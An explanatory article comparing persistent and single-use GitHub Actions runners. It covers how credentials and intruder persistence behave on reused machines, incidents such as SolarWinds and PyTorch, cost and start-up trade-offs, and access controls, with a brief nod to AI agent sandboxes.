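# Persistent and single-use CI runners, and what they suggest for AI agent sandboxes

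## What a runner does and what a job leaves behind

Continuous integration (CI) is the automatic building and testing of code whenever it changes. A runner is the machine that does this work, and a job is a unit of work that the CI service sends to it. Some organisations use persistent runners, which they keep for months and send job after job. Others use single-use (or ephemeral) runners, which they remove after one job. The choice affects speed, cost, and how long an intruder who gets malicious code into one job can stay on the machine. Security researchers call this ability to stay on a machine persistence. Developers of AI agents face a similar choice about sandboxes, the isolated machines or containers in which agents run code.

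Most of the public evidence concerns GitHub Actions, the CI service of the code-hosting site GitHub. It began in 2018, added CI in August 2019 and is free for public repositories. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026), a survey of attacks on the service and defences against them, cites GitHub's own figures showing that Actions grew from about 23 million jobs a day at the start of 2024 to 71 million after the company rebuilt the underlying system.

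### One job from start to finish

Suppose a developer fixes a function that misreads dates and sends the change to the project's repository, the shared store of its code and history. The repository contains workflow files, which specify what should happen automatically and when. A workflow is triggered by what GitHub calls an event, such as a new change to the code, a newly opened issue, or a scheduled time. The workflow might define two jobs, one to build and test the program on Linux and one to do so on Windows. Each job consists of steps, which run either a script or an "action", a reusable piece of automation that often comes from outside the project. All the steps of a job run on the same runner, so the test step can use the program that the build step produced.

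Each job also has labels that describe the runner it needs. If the labels call for one of the project's own machines, GitHub looks for a matching runner that is online and idle, and sends it the job. If the runner does not pick up the job within 60 seconds, GitHub puts it back in the queue for another machine. If no matching runner is online, the job waits for up to 24 hours and then fails. The runner software opens the connection to GitHub, so a machine inside a company network can take jobs as long as the network allows outgoing connections.

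Before the job starts, GitHub creates a job token for it, a short-lived credential named GITHUB_TOKEN. The job uses the token to act on the repository, for instance to download the code or, if the token's permissions allow it, to change the code or publish a release. The token works only for that repository and expires when the job finishes. It lasts at most six hours on GitHub's own machines, which is also the longest a job may run there, and at most 24 hours on a project's machines, where a job may run for up to five days.

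Some jobs need credentials besides the token. A release job, for example, may have to log in to a cloud provider or to the registry from which users download the software. The project stores these credentials with GitHub, which calls them secrets, and the workflow passes them to the jobs that need them. A secret typically works until somebody replaces it, which can be months after the job ends. Publishing the next version may require several secrets, though testing the date fix probably requires none.

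When a job's last step ends, the developer sees a log and whether the job passed, and the job token stops working. What happens to the machine depends on who owns it.

### Why credentials are readable while the job runs

A program that uploads a release has to present the key to the registry, so the key must be on the runner in usable form at that moment. According to *Compromised runners*, a page of GitHub's security documentation, credentials are usually in an environment variable, a script file that the runner writes to disk for a step, or memory. GitHub clears from memory the secrets that a workflow never refers to, but it accepts that a determined attacker can collect the job token and every secret the workflow does use. Malicious code inside a job, perhaps from a tampered software package, can therefore usually get at whatever the job can.

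Secret masking and token expiry protect less than they appear to. GitHub masks secrets in the log, but the masking relies largely on finding the exact value, so code in the job can print the value in altered form. The code can also send the value to an outside server without printing it. The job token's expiry helps only if an attacker is slow to use the token. GitHub notes that an attacker can automate the theft and use the token within fractions of a second, while the job is still running.

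None of this depends on whether the runner is new or reused. On a reused runner, code from one job may also still be on the machine when another job's credentials arrive.

### Who owns the machine

GitHub supplies its own runners. Each is a new virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, and GitHub destroys it when the job ends. The exceptions are the smallest runners, which have a single processor and are containers on a shared virtual machine. (A container isolates a group of programs from the rest of a machine but relies on the same operating-system core.) GitHub updates the software on its standard machines weekly, and the project has no maintenance to do.

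A self-hosted runner is a machine that the project or company operates itself. GitHub's *Self-hosted runners* gives the usual reasons for having one: more memory or processing power, particular software, access to services on a local network, or hardware that the company already pays for. The owner must also keep the operating system updated. *Self-hosted runners* and Microsoft's *Manage runners*, training material from GitHub's parent company, both note that self-hosted runners, unlike GitHub's own machines, don't need a clean instance for every job. GitHub's list presents this as a convenience, which it is for many owners. In the sense that matters for security, a clean machine holds nothing that an earlier job could have written or left running.

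An owner who follows the standard instructions gets a persistent runner. GitHub's *Adding self-hosted runners* lists three tasks: download the runner software, register it with GitHub using a token that expires after an hour, and start it. The terminal then shows that the runner is listening for jobs, and after the first job the runner listens for the next one. Those steps don't prompt the owner to limit the runner to a single job. The owner can request single-use registration, but must still wipe the machine afterwards.

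This default probably matters more than its minor place in the documentation suggests. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, the security researcher Adnan Khan observed that many people will not read the documentation if they can get a runner working without it. He found that some fairly large organisations, including GitHub itself for several months in 2023, had attached persistent runners to public repositories and left the related settings at their defaults.

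### What survives on a reused machine

Files are the most common thing a job leaves behind. A job downloads software packages, compiles code and writes temporary data, and any files that aren't deleted remain for the next job. Much of this is useful, since a later build can skip downloading packages that are already there.

A job can also replace a compiler or another tool that later jobs call by name. Those jobs will then run the replacement, even though their workflow files haven't changed. A job can also start a background process that keeps running after the job has reported its result. According to adnanthekhan, both kinds of change outlast a job on a runner that its owner set up with the standard steps.

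A job may also leave a container running, and a job with access to Docker, which manages containers on many runners, can look into other containers on the machine and run commands in them. GitHub's *Secure use reference* mentions this risk and a simpler one, in which a program receives a secret in the command that starts it and another job on the same runner reads that command in the machine's list of running programs.

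The damage can spread beyond a single project. Owners can register a runner for a whole organisation or for an enterprise with several organisations, and GitHub may then send it jobs from many repositories. Whatever a job from a neglected test repository leaves on the runner is still there when a job from the main product runs.

Runners clean up some of what a job leaves behind. On a reused machine, the standard action for downloading a repository first cleans the copy the previous job left, and the job's log records the cleaning. Khan treated that log message as a nearly always accurate sign of a persistent runner. The scripts the runner writes for individual steps, which may contain secrets, also stay in its temporary directory only until the run ends.

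This cleaning is meant to stop an old build from confusing a new one. It covers only the directory that holds the project's code, so an intruder can avoid it by putting files elsewhere on the machine. Khan learned this by accident while testing GitHub's runners in 2023. On one machine, a bug in his script put his remote-access program inside the project directory, and the next scheduled build removed it. On another machine, where he had not made that mistake, his access survived.

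Better cleaning would not fully solve this, because the cleaning software runs on the machine it is supposed to clean and may depend on tools that an earlier job has altered. Deleting a job's scripts when it ends keeps the next job from reading them, but a process left running by an earlier job can still read them before they are deleted. GitHub says that untrusted code can persistently compromise a self-hosted runner, and that such runners are not guaranteed to have a clean machine.

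### How a stranger's code reaches the runner

Open-source projects take changes from strangers. A contributor edits the code in a fork, which is a personal copy of the repository, then opens a pull request asking the maintainers to merge the change into the original. The maintainers want test results before they decide, so the CI service may build the proposed code and execute it in tests before anyone has accepted it.

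Under the ordinary trigger for pull requests, GitHub gives a job from a fork of a public repository a read-only job token and no secrets. A stranger who opens such a pull request therefore controls a nearly empty machine for the length of one job if the runner is GitHub-hosted, but a machine that the project will use again if the runner is self-hosted and persistent.

It is hard to keep outside contributions off self-hosted machines. For an ordinary fork pull request, GitHub takes the workflow file from a trial merge of the contributor's version with the project's version, so the contributor can rewrite the workflow, including the label that selects the runner. Khan pointed out that a fork can use this to reach a self-hosted runner that normally never runs code from forks, as long as the repository has access to that runner. Owners can limit that access by sorting runners into groups. By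 default, GitHub bars public repositories from using the runners in a group, but an owner can change this setting.

GitHub recommends using self-hosted runners only with private repositories. This reduces the number of possible attackers but still leaves some, since anyone who can read a private repository can generally fork it and open a pull request.

### The approval setting

In April 2021, GitHub (2021) began to require that someone with write access to the repository approve workflow runs from first-time contributors. Under the default setting in 2023, once a project had merged a contribution from an account, later pull requests from that account ran without approval, whatever code they contained. Khan met this condition in GitHub's own repository by correcting a single character, and the attack that year on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also began with a small accepted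 fix.

The default was the same in August 2026. GitHub offers three levels of approval. The loosest requires it only for people who are new to both GitHub and the project, the default requires it for anyone whose work the project has never merged, and the strictest requires it for everyone outside the project and its organisation. GitHub now warns on the settings page that a malicious user could get past either of the first two by having a typo fix merged. It says the setting is meant to limit unexpected use of computing resources on GitHub-hosted runners, and that owners of self-hosted runners must consider the risk of hostile code whichever level they choose.

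Even the strictest approval level depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* asks maintainers to inspect the proposed changes before approving a run, and to be especially alert to changes in workflow files. But tests and build scripts also execute on the runner, so a hostile line in one of them can do as much harm as one in a workflow file, and a tired reviewer may well miss it in a long pull request.

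GitHub tightened other defaults in 2026, mostly around a different trigger. `pull_request_target`, which GitHub introduced in 2020, runs the project's own workflow in response to a fork pull request, with access to secrets and a token that can write. The approval setting does not apply to it. Some projects also used the trigger to run the fork's code, which gave strangers those credentials. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) changed its standard action for downloading code to refuse common forms of this mistake, but left the ordinary pull request trigger unchanged. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then announced that the service would block the privileged trigger in public repositories unless an owner allows it. These changes protect secrets on every kind of runner, but they do not stop an ordinary fork pull request from reaching a persistent one. TechRepublic's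 *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reported that GitHub also began to hold suspicious runs automatically until a repository owner approves them, which might stop such a pull request.

A job that a stranger starts from a fork gets a read-only token and no secrets, so it has little worth stealing. The project's own jobs often have more. Houwing notes that GitHub made the job token read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories, so older projects kept a token that could write to almost everything in the repository unless their owners changed the setting. On a persistent runner, a process that the fork's job left behind can wait for one of the project's own jobs to start.

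## The case for destroying the machine after every job

Destroying the machine after each job keeps any leftover process from reaching the next one. GitHub does this with its own standard runners and recommends single-use runners to many customers who operate their own. The top level of SLSA, a supply-chain security standard, requires a fresh environment for every build. Some of the researchers who broke into reused runners also recommend single-use runners, though not as the first fix. These groups have different concerns, so an objection that answers one may not answer the others.

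### Who recommends it, and for what

GitHub introduced single-use registration in September 2021 for owners who want each job to start from a clean image. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* now recommends single-use runners for autoscaling, the practice of adding and removing runners as demand changes, and advises against persistent ones. One reason is operational: GitHub cannot always guarantee that it won't assign a job to a persistent runner that is shutting down. Single-use runners avoid this problem because each gets only one job. The other reasons concern security. The owner can automate a clean environment for each job, which limits the exposure of sensitive material from earlier jobs, and a compromised runner is less likely to receive new jobs.

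GitHub's recommendation is for autoscaled runners, so it doesn't strictly cover a company that keeps one Mac to build its iPhone app, though the security reasons apply to that Mac too. Elsewhere, GitHub warns that destroying a runner after each job may not work as well as the owner intends, depending partly on how the owner registers the runner.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is stricter. The standard grades builds from level 1 to level 3, largely by how far a user can trust the provenance, a record of what a build platform produced, from which source code and by what process. At level 3 of the current version, 1.2, one build must not be able to "persist or influence the build environment of a subsequent build", even if both belong to the same project, so "an ephemeral build environment MUST be provisioned for each build." Builds that overlap in time must not be able to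 affect each other, and no build may plant false entries in a cache of saved files that another build uses.

SLSA's *Build*, an overview of the levels, recommends level 3 for most software releases and notes that reaching it usually takes significant changes to an existing build platform. The recommendation doesn't cover ordinary tests, so a project could test on a persistent runner, release from a GitHub-hosted one, and still meet the isolation rule for its releases. The rule also has a gap, because a level 3 build may call out to a self-hosted runner outside the platform's trust boundary, and SLSA sets no conditions on that machine.

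P-SSCRM, a framework for managing supply-chain risk, takes the same position as SLSA. Its *E.2.8 Hardened and isolated builds* calls for an environment that exists solely for one build, and cites "Build Workers Should be Single Use", a recommendation from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body.

On his blog, adnanthekhan, Khan named the attack technique "Self-Hosted Runner Takeover". His January 2024 definition requires a public repository, a persistent runner attached to it, and no approval requirement for pull request workflows. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the attack as he defines it. Khan recommended stricter approval first because it is the easiest to change. He also reported that he and his colleague John Stawinski had exploited single-use runners. After attacking PyTorch, the two researchers advised projects to run fork pull requests only on GitHub-hosted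 runners, and to use isolated, single-use machines if they had to host their own.

### Why token expiry depends on the machine

The security argument for single-use machines starts from the job token's expiry. GitHub notes that a stolen token is no longer useful once the job ends, so an attacker who copies it and leaves the machine may have only minutes to use it.

An intruder who stays on the machine, however, can wait for the next job after a stolen token expires and steal that job's token too. Each token expires as GitHub designed it to, but the intruder still has access to the repository whenever a suitable job is running, for as long as they remain on the machine.

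GitHub advises owners to replace stored secrets periodically so that a stolen one works for less time. But if an intruder is still on the runner, the next job that needs the secret brings the new version to that machine. A company that suspects a theft and replaces its cloud key, but keeps using the same runner, may give the new key to the same intruder.

GitHub also recommends that jobs get temporary credentials directly from the cloud provider, through a protocol called OpenID Connect, so that the project no longer has to store a long-lived key. This is an improvement against an attacker who copies a key and leaves, but it does much less against one who stays on the runner, because each job collects its temporary credential there. As projects replace long-lived keys with temporary ones, the lifetime of the machine probably matters more, since staying on a runner becomes the main way to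 keep access.

Destroying the machine after each job removes the intruder's access at about the same time as the job's token expires. To get another token, the intruder has to get into another job. If they get in through an ordinary fork pull request, each attempt yields only that job's read-only token. Expiry then limits the loss to one job, as intended.

The argument works only if jobs with valuable credentials run on the machine that the intruder has reached, and the intruder's process can read what those jobs receive. If the owner keeps release jobs on separate machines, an intruder may gain little from a persistent test runner. The argument also assumes that the intruder got in through one job. Someone who has tampered with a software package that every job installs gets into every fresh machine too.

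### Counting the exposed tokens

A small calculation gives a sense of the scale. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that a persistent runner takes 40 jobs a day, that a quarter of those jobs have a token with write access to the repository, and that an intruder stays for five days. The number of write tokens that reach the machine in that time is

jobs per day × share with write access × days = 40 × 0.25 × 5 = 50.

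If the owner destroys the machine after every job, the intruder gets none beyond the token of the job that let them in.

The five days are how long Khan stayed on one of GitHub's runners in July 2023. He reported the weakness the day after he got in and removed his access once he saw GitHub making changes, so an intruder who told nobody might have stayed much longer. The other two figures are invented, and the real values will vary widely between projects. The table changes one figure at a time.

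| Case | Jobs a day | Share with write access | Days on the machine | Write tokens exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 25% | 5 | 50 |
| Runner twice as busy | 80 | 25% | 5 | 100 |
| Fewer jobs with write access | 40 | 10% | 5 | 20 |
| No jobs with write access | 40 | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| Owner removes the intruder after a day | 40 | 25% | 1 | 10 |
| Nobody notices for 30 days | 40 | 25% | 30 | 300 |
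| Owner destroys the machine after every job | 40 | 25% | None after the first job | 0 beyond the intruder's own job |

The result is the product of the three figures, so halving any one of them halves it. But owners can control some of the figures better than others. The number of jobs depends mostly on how much work the developers do. Spreading the jobs over more machines means fewer jobs on each, though an intruder may get onto several machines.

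The share of jobs with write access is easier to change. An owner can make tokens read-only by default, or run the jobs that need write access on a separate group of runners. If the share falls to zero, a persistent runner exposes no write tokens, just as if it were destroyed after every job. But someone has to keep the share at zero as developers add workflows, and one careless change to a workflow file is enough to raise it again.

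On a persistent runner, how many days an intruder stays depends on whether anybody notices. Destroying the machine after every job limits the stay to one job even if nobody notices, which neither expiry nor monitoring can do.

As a compromise, an owner might wipe the machine every night. In the example, an intruder could then collect at most ten write tokens before the next wipe, or about five on average if they arrived at a random time of day. That is far fewer than 50, and wiping the machine nightly is much less trouble than creating a new one every 36 minutes.

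The number of tokens stolen for one repository is a poor measure of harm, however, because a single write token may be enough to alter a release. The time until the intruder gets the first write token may be a better measure. If jobs with write access arrive at random, the intruder waits for four jobs on average, or under two and a half hours. After ten jobs, which take six hours, the chance that at least one had write access is about 94%, and after a full day it is practically certain. Finding the intruder after one day instead of five cuts the count from 50 to 10 but hardly changes the chance that they got a usable token. For an owner whose main fear is one malicious release, a nightly wipe or faster detection therefore reduces the risk much less than it reduces the token count in the table.

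Further tokens mostly give an intruder more time and wider access. If each job lasts 20 minutes, ten jobs a day with write access keep a live write token on the machine for 200 minutes. The extra time helps with an attack that takes several steps. On a runner that serves a whole organisation, later tokens may also give access to other repositories.

The calculation leaves out stored secrets, and including them would make the persistent runner look worse. A cloud key keeps working after the job ends, so the intruder needs to see it only once. An intruder who stays longer can see more kinds of job, including some that run rarely. A monthly release job might hold the project's most valuable key, and an intruder who stays for five days would probably miss it.

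### Tampering with later builds

An intruder who stays on a build machine can also change what later jobs produce, without stealing any credentials. The precedent is the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, which came to light in December 2020. *SUNSPOT*, a January 2021 analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate, describes the program the intruders left in the build environment. The program started whenever the machine booted and checked every second for a running build. When it found a build of SolarWinds' Orion product, it replaced one source file with a version that contained a back door, then restored the original when the build ended.

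SolarWinds found that the intruders had not modified its source code repository, so reviewing the stored code would not have revealed the back door. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded affected versions, and the company estimated that the intruders used the back door to hack fewer than 100 of them. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the program began inserting the back door on 20 February 2020, and the intruders removed their code that June. The company learned of the attack six months later.

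SLSA lists SolarWinds as its example of an attack on the build process. If the company had made a new build machine from a clean template before every build, the intruders' program would have disappeared with the old machine. That might not have stopped the intruders, who had been in the company's development environment and internal systems for at least nine months before a trial run in October 2019. With that much access, they might have reinstalled the program or altered the template.

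A fresh machine is only as clean as the template it comes from. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, has the platform compare a machine's starting state with known good values before sending it a build. Version 1.2 of the standard has no such requirement.

In June 2022, SolarWinds itself announced a new build system whose environments "self-destruct after completing a specific task". The system also builds the software along several parallel paths, so the company can compare the results and detect a change made on only one of them. SolarWinds had earlier described three separate build environments with separate credentials, which would force an intruder to repeat the same attack in each.

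### Repeatable builds and easier recovery

Apart from security, single-use machines make job results more reliable. VEXXHOST, a cloud company, argues that a job's result should reflect the code and inputs it received, not what ran on the same machine an hour earlier. On a persistent runner, leftover files can make a broken build pass or a sound one fail.

Splunk's *The 13 Things That Make a Good Build System* describes faults that a reused build machine can hide. If a program depends on code from an outside repository, its build can keep working after somebody deletes that repository because the machine still has a copy. A setup step may work only once, and nobody notices because later builds skip it. Developers may discover such faults only when the machine breaks and they have to replace it, perhaps while trying to publish an urgent fix. A clean machine exposes these faults in the next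 build. Splunk considers a separate machine, virtual machine or container for each build the best way to isolate builds.

A clean start doesn't guarantee identical results, though. Two fresh machines that each download the newest version of a library may build different programs if its maintainers publish an update between the two downloads. SLSA therefore distinguishes isolated builds from "hermetic" ones, which roughly means builds without network access, and its level 3 requires only isolation. P-SSCRM calls for both. Developers who want the same output every time also have to fix the versions of everything they download, which they can do on a persistent runner too.

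Recovery after an intrusion should also be simpler. The owner of a compromised persistent runner has to work out what the intruder changed, using tools on that machine that the intruder may have altered. The owner must then review every job run since the intrusion began, 200 in the illustrative case, because any of them might have exposed a credential or produced an altered program. If every job had its own machine and the intruder reached only one, the owner would have to examine one job and replace any secrets it held, but would have no machine to clean.

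The SolarWinds investigation shows how hard this work can be. After about five months, SolarWinds was still finishing an inquiry that had covered terabytes of data. A forensic team from the accounting firm KPMG had examined the build environments and old firewall and access logs. Single-use build machines would have spared the company only part of this work, because the intruders had also been in its email and other internal systems.

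Destroying a machine can also make an investigation harder, because it destroys any evidence on the machine. GitHub recommends that owners send the runner's logs to outside storage before using single-use runners in production. Those logs come from the runner application and may not show what a malicious program did elsewhere on the machine. To find that out, an owner would have to collect other records while the job was running.

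## The case for keeping machines between jobs

A reused machine preserves evidence of an intrusion, but owners usually keep machines for more ordinary reasons. Some jobs need hardware that can't be created on demand. A machine that already has the right tools and files can start work immediately, and a small team may not have time to automate replacing it. Owners can still protect a reused machine by controlling who may run code on it.

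### Scarce hardware

Optiver, a trading firm, tests some of its code on FPGA cards, which have circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Lane explains in *Building visibility into a CI platform* that when the firm needs another runner with such a card, someone has to install the card by hand, and may have to buy a server first. Optiver can't add these machines quickly when developers are busy, so jobs wait in queues that often peak around lunchtime.

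For an owner in this position, rebuilding a machine takes time away from jobs. Suppose each job lasts 20 minutes and a rebuild takes six. A reused machine can finish three jobs an hour, but one rebuilt after every job can finish only about 2.3. The owner would need 30% more cards to do the same work. In a cloud, the owner could start the next machine while the current job was still running and would lose almost no time.

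The need for a graphics processor (GPU) is a weaker reason to own a machine now that GitHub rents out Linux machines with GPUs, at $0.052 a minute according to its *Actions runner pricing*. However, *Addressing Reproducibility Challenges in HPC with Continuous Integration* (2025) points out that customers can't specify the underlying hardware. Developers of supercomputing code may want to test it on the machine that will run it.

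*Linac* (2026), which describes a library for linear algebra on Nvidia GPUs, gives a similar reason for using a self-hosted runner. The project's runner is a container that registers with GitHub when it starts and deregisters when it shuts down, so the software can be replaced while the GPU stays in place. Some owners of scarce hardware can therefore keep a machine and reset its software environment between jobs, although the reset takes time.

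Other owners have to run their own machines for reasons unrelated to speed. Bos's *Best practices for using GitHub private runners* mentions companies whose policy requires builds to run in their own data centre, and licensed software that works only in the company's own environment.

### How much time reuse saves

Engineers at the Guardian newspaper moved the CI for their iPhone app from GitHub's Macs to an unused Mac Mini in the office. The Guardian's *Faster, cheaper, messier* compares the 99 days before and after the move. Unit tests ran 50% faster, finished builds uploaded 60% faster, and the monthly bill fell by about £400. Slightly more jobs failed, which the team attributed partly to early problems with the new machine.

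These figures combine the effect of using a different machine with the effect of reusing it. The team gave each run its own folder for build output and deleted leftovers after each job, so much of the improvement may have come from faster hardware rather than from files kept between jobs.

The start-up delay is easier to isolate. An idle persistent runner can begin a job almost at once, but a new machine has to start up first. *GitHub Actions Self-Hosted Runners on AWS EC2*, an engineer's account of running jobs on rented Amazon machines, reports a delay of five to seven minutes with a plain copy of the operating system. The delay fell to about 90 seconds after the engineer built a template with the tools already installed. The usual delay on GitHub's own machines is 30 to 60 seconds, according to the same account.

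A 90-second delay adds 15% to a ten-minute build but 75% to a two-minute test, so the case for reuse is strongest for teams that run many short jobs. Vendors claim much shorter delays. *How we launch GitHub Actions runners in 5 seconds* (Batista, 2025) describes launching new machines at Depot, which sells runners. RunsOn claims in *Warm pools* that jobs wait under ten seconds if the owner keeps machines ready in advance, though the owner may then pay for idle machines. If ordinary teams can match these figures, start-up delay is a poor reason to reuse a machine.

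A new machine also lacks the packages and compiled code that earlier jobs produced. Many projects cache these files for later jobs, but transferring the cache takes time, which *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (2026) measured using 611,501 job logs. *How Developers Adopt, Use, and Evolve CI/CD Caching* (2026) examined 952 GitHub repositories, 266 of which used caching, and found that developers had to update their cache settings frequently, often to fix problems. A persistent runner avoids much of this work because the files are already on its disk.

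However, a good shared cache can recover much of the lost time. SmolForge's *A 14-Second Checkout Still Produced a 16-Minute Build* reports that saved archives cut a repeat download of a large repository from about two minutes to 14 seconds, but one full run still took almost 16 minutes. After the developers removed repeated compilation and reorganised the cache, a later run took about four and a half minutes, down from about 14. Huang's *Cutting our CI time in half thanks to custom AWS runners* reports that CI time at Wecasa, a home-services company, fell from about 33 minutes to about 15. Wecasa changed its CI service, machines and caching together, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

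### One team's monthly bill

The workload in the token calculation was 40 jobs a day of 20 minutes each. For a private repository with 22 working days a month, that makes 880 jobs and 17,600 minutes a month. GitHub charges $0.062 a minute for a standard Mac and $0.006 for a standard two-core Linux machine. The team could instead buy and power its own machine for, say, $50 a month, and a developer whose time costs $75 an hour might spend four hours a month maintaining it. The workload, the $50 and the cost of upkeep are invented.

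| Monthly cost | Mac | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub-hosted runner | $1,091 | $106 |
| Persistent runner: machine and power | $50 | $50 |
| Persistent runner: four hours of upkeep | $300 | $300 |
| Persistent runner: total | $350 | $350 |
| Cost per job, GitHub-hosted | $1.24 | $0.12 |
| Cost per job, persistent | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Upkeep at which the two options cost the same | About 14 hours | About 45 minutes |

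The team saves about $740 a month by owning a Mac and loses about $245 a month by owning a Linux machine. The result depends mostly on GitHub's price and the developer's time, and hardly at all on the machine's price. The comparison leaves out the small monthly allowance in GitHub's plans, and including it would favour GitHub slightly.

The team could also own its machines and use each one for only one job. Start-up delays of 90 seconds a job would add 22 hours of waiting a month. The machine time would cost only about $8 at GitHub's Linux rate, but if developers lost even a tenth of those hours, their time would cost $165.

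Reports of large savings usually compare owned machines with rented ones, not persistent runners with single-use ones. *How we cut our CI bill 85% on Magic Containers* (Demchenko, 2026) reports a fall from $407 to $60 a month, but Demchenko works for the company that sells the platform. Medina-Erhardt and Peuser say in *CI/CD on bare metal* that their web agency halved its costs by moving from cloud virtual machines to physical machines.

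Obvious' *The CI Engine* describes a 200-core physical machine that costs roughly $1,000 a month and runs the company's full tests in under 30 seconds. Running two of GitHub's 96-core Linux runners for about 33 hours would cost the same. Obvious gets its speed partly from saved copies of a prepared disk, so it doesn't have to rely on what the previous job left behind.

Public projects have much less to gain, because GitHub lets them use its standard runners, including Macs, for free and charges only for larger machines and GPUs. The financial case for a self-hosted runner is therefore weakest for public projects, where strangers can most easily submit code. Few jobs seem to use self-hosted runners at all. They handled only 0.8% of runs in the GitHub Actions data behind *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025).

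### The work of looking after machines

The estimate of four hours of upkeep may be too low or too high. The Guardian's developers had to delete old versions of Apple's development tools, watch the disk space and restart the machine if it crashed. A failed release job could leave login data behind that made later jobs fail, so they wrote steps to remove it. The developers still judged the gains worth the effort.

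The engineer who used Amazon's machines reached the opposite conclusion and would now choose single-use runners from the start. The engineer found that a persistent runner is easy to set up, but that managing its disk and checking its health gradually become manual work.

Automating the replacement takes skill, too. In *Your PC Is a Build Agent*, Blake (2026) describes converting a persistent runner on a home computer to single use. After its first job, the runner restarted with a registration that GitHub had already deleted, so it looked healthy but never received another job. Each job also needs a new registration token, which Blake gets using a longer-lived credential with administrative rights over the repository. A persistent runner doesn't need such a credential after its first registration, so a team that switches to single-use runners to reduce risk could add a new one by storing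 the credential carelessly.

GitHub has promised to make this work easier. Its plans for 2026 include a software kit that customers could use to build their own scaling systems for containers, virtual machines or physical machines (GitHub, 2025). The kit would not require Kubernetes, a complicated system for managing containers. Tools like this weaken the argument that single-use runners are practical only for large companies, although someone still has to set them up.

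### The charge GitHub postponed

On 16 December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would charge $0.002 a minute for jobs on self-hosted runners in private repositories from March 2026. It explained that customers who rented its machines had been subsidising the service that schedules everyone's jobs. It also cut the price of its own runners by up to 39% from January 2026, with the $0.002 charge included in the new prices.

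GitHub estimated that 96% of customers would see no change in their bills. Of the rest, 85% would pay less and 15% (0.6% of all customers) would pay more, with a median increase of about $13. Many developers still objected to paying for work done on their own machines. GitHub had postponed the charge by 18 December, according to Techzine's *GitHub bends to criticism and delays paid self-hosting of runners*.

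Self-hosted minutes were still free on 15 November 2026, when Unwin checked GitHub's documentation for *GitHub Actions pricing in 2026* (2026). GitHub kept the price cut and said it would re-evaluate the charge for self-hosted minutes, so owners can't rule out a new version.

For the team in the table, the charge would add $35 a month to the cost of its own machine. Its Mac would still be far cheaper than GitHub's, and its Linux machine would be a slightly worse bargain. The charge would not favour persistent runners over single-use ones, since GitHub planned to charge for both.

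### Controlling who can use the machine

Access controls can stop hostile code before it runs, so they can also protect the credentials in the first job, which destroying the machine afterward cannot do. If the controls always worked, the owner would have little security reason to discard the machine. PyTorch relied on layers of such controls after an intrusion into its own systems.

How well they work depends on how the attacker gets in. An attacker might send a pull request from a fork, use a developer's stolen account, or tamper with a dependency, meaning a package or action that the project gets from someone else. A maintainer might also approve a hostile change by mistake.

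| Control | Stranger's pull request | Stolen account | Poisoned dependency | Mistaken approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private repositories only | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Makes it less likely |
| Approval for all outside contributors | Stops it until someone approves | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Runner groups | Stop it in excluded repositories | Stop it in excluded repositories | Stop it in excluded repositories | Stop it in excluded repositories |
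| Named workflows only | Stops a rewritten workflow | Depends on what the account can change | No effect | Stops a rewritten workflow |
| Separate machines by level of trust | Limit the damage | Limit the damage if the account can't start trusted jobs | Limit the damage if trusted jobs don't use it | Limit the damage |
| Little network access | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

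Strangers can't fork a private repository because they can't read it. But Blake points out that private projects install the same public packages and actions as everyone else, and a malicious one runs as soon as a job uses it. GitHub also lets owners of private repositories send secrets and write tokens to jobs from forks. If an owner turns these settings on, someone who steals a colleague's read-only account could get more from a fork than a stranger normally gets from a public project.

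BoostSecurity, a software-security company, warns that the rule also has to cover the organisation's settings, because a fork can choose its own runner. An owner who only searches the workflow files for self-hosted runners could miss the risk.

The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, recommends the strictest approval setting, which requires approval for every outside contributor, and a manual review of each outside run. This stops attackers from bypassing approval by first getting a typo fix merged, but it doesn't protect against the misuse of accounts that already belong to the project. In the March 2025 attack on tj-actions, a set of widely used actions, Houwing thinks the attackers most likely got the access token of the project's bot through another compromised action.

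Some owners require a second approval before a job can receive the secrets for a release. GitHub warns that on a self-hosted runner, the approved job still doesn't run in an isolated environment. A process left by an earlier job could therefore steal the secrets, even if the reviewer checked the release carefully.

Runner groups let an owner restrict a set of runners to specific repositories, which keeps a neglected test project off the machine that builds the main product. The owner has to maintain the list of repositories, and according to GitHub's *Managing access to self-hosted runners using groups*, a runner registered without a named group goes into the organisation's default group. Within the permitted repositories, the restriction doesn't stop a thief who has the same access as an honest developer from using the runners.

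Bos recommends at least one machine for each repository if the runners are persistent. Otherwise, a poisoned package that one project downloads may stay in the machine's package cache, where another project's job will use it. Runners on the same machine may share that cache, so giving each project its own runner isn't enough.

Owners can also restrict a runner group to particular workflows at a particular version, such as the one on the project's main branch. GitHub then gives access only to jobs defined directly in those workflows. This should prevent a stranger from sending the machine a new job, but a hostile test can still run if a permitted workflow builds the stranger's code. An attacker who can change the main branch may also be able to change the permitted workflow. Fixing the workflow to one exact version prevents that, but the attacker could still change the code it builds.

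An owner can **separate machines by level of trust**, for example by testing outside contributions on one machine and building releases on another. Then a mistaken approval exposes the test machine but not the release keys. This is probably the best substitute for destroying machines after each job, because it still helps after an intruder has got in. It fails if a poisoned package reaches both machines or if they share files. Houwing describes how attackers who got into one workflow poisoned a shared cache in the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. The project's release workflow then used the cache to build two malicious releases.

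A test runner rarely needs to reach a company's customer database, and blocking that connection helps against all four kinds of attack. The owner can also block most outgoing traffic, which makes stolen data harder to send out. But the runner has to reach GitHub, and an attacker can use that connection too.

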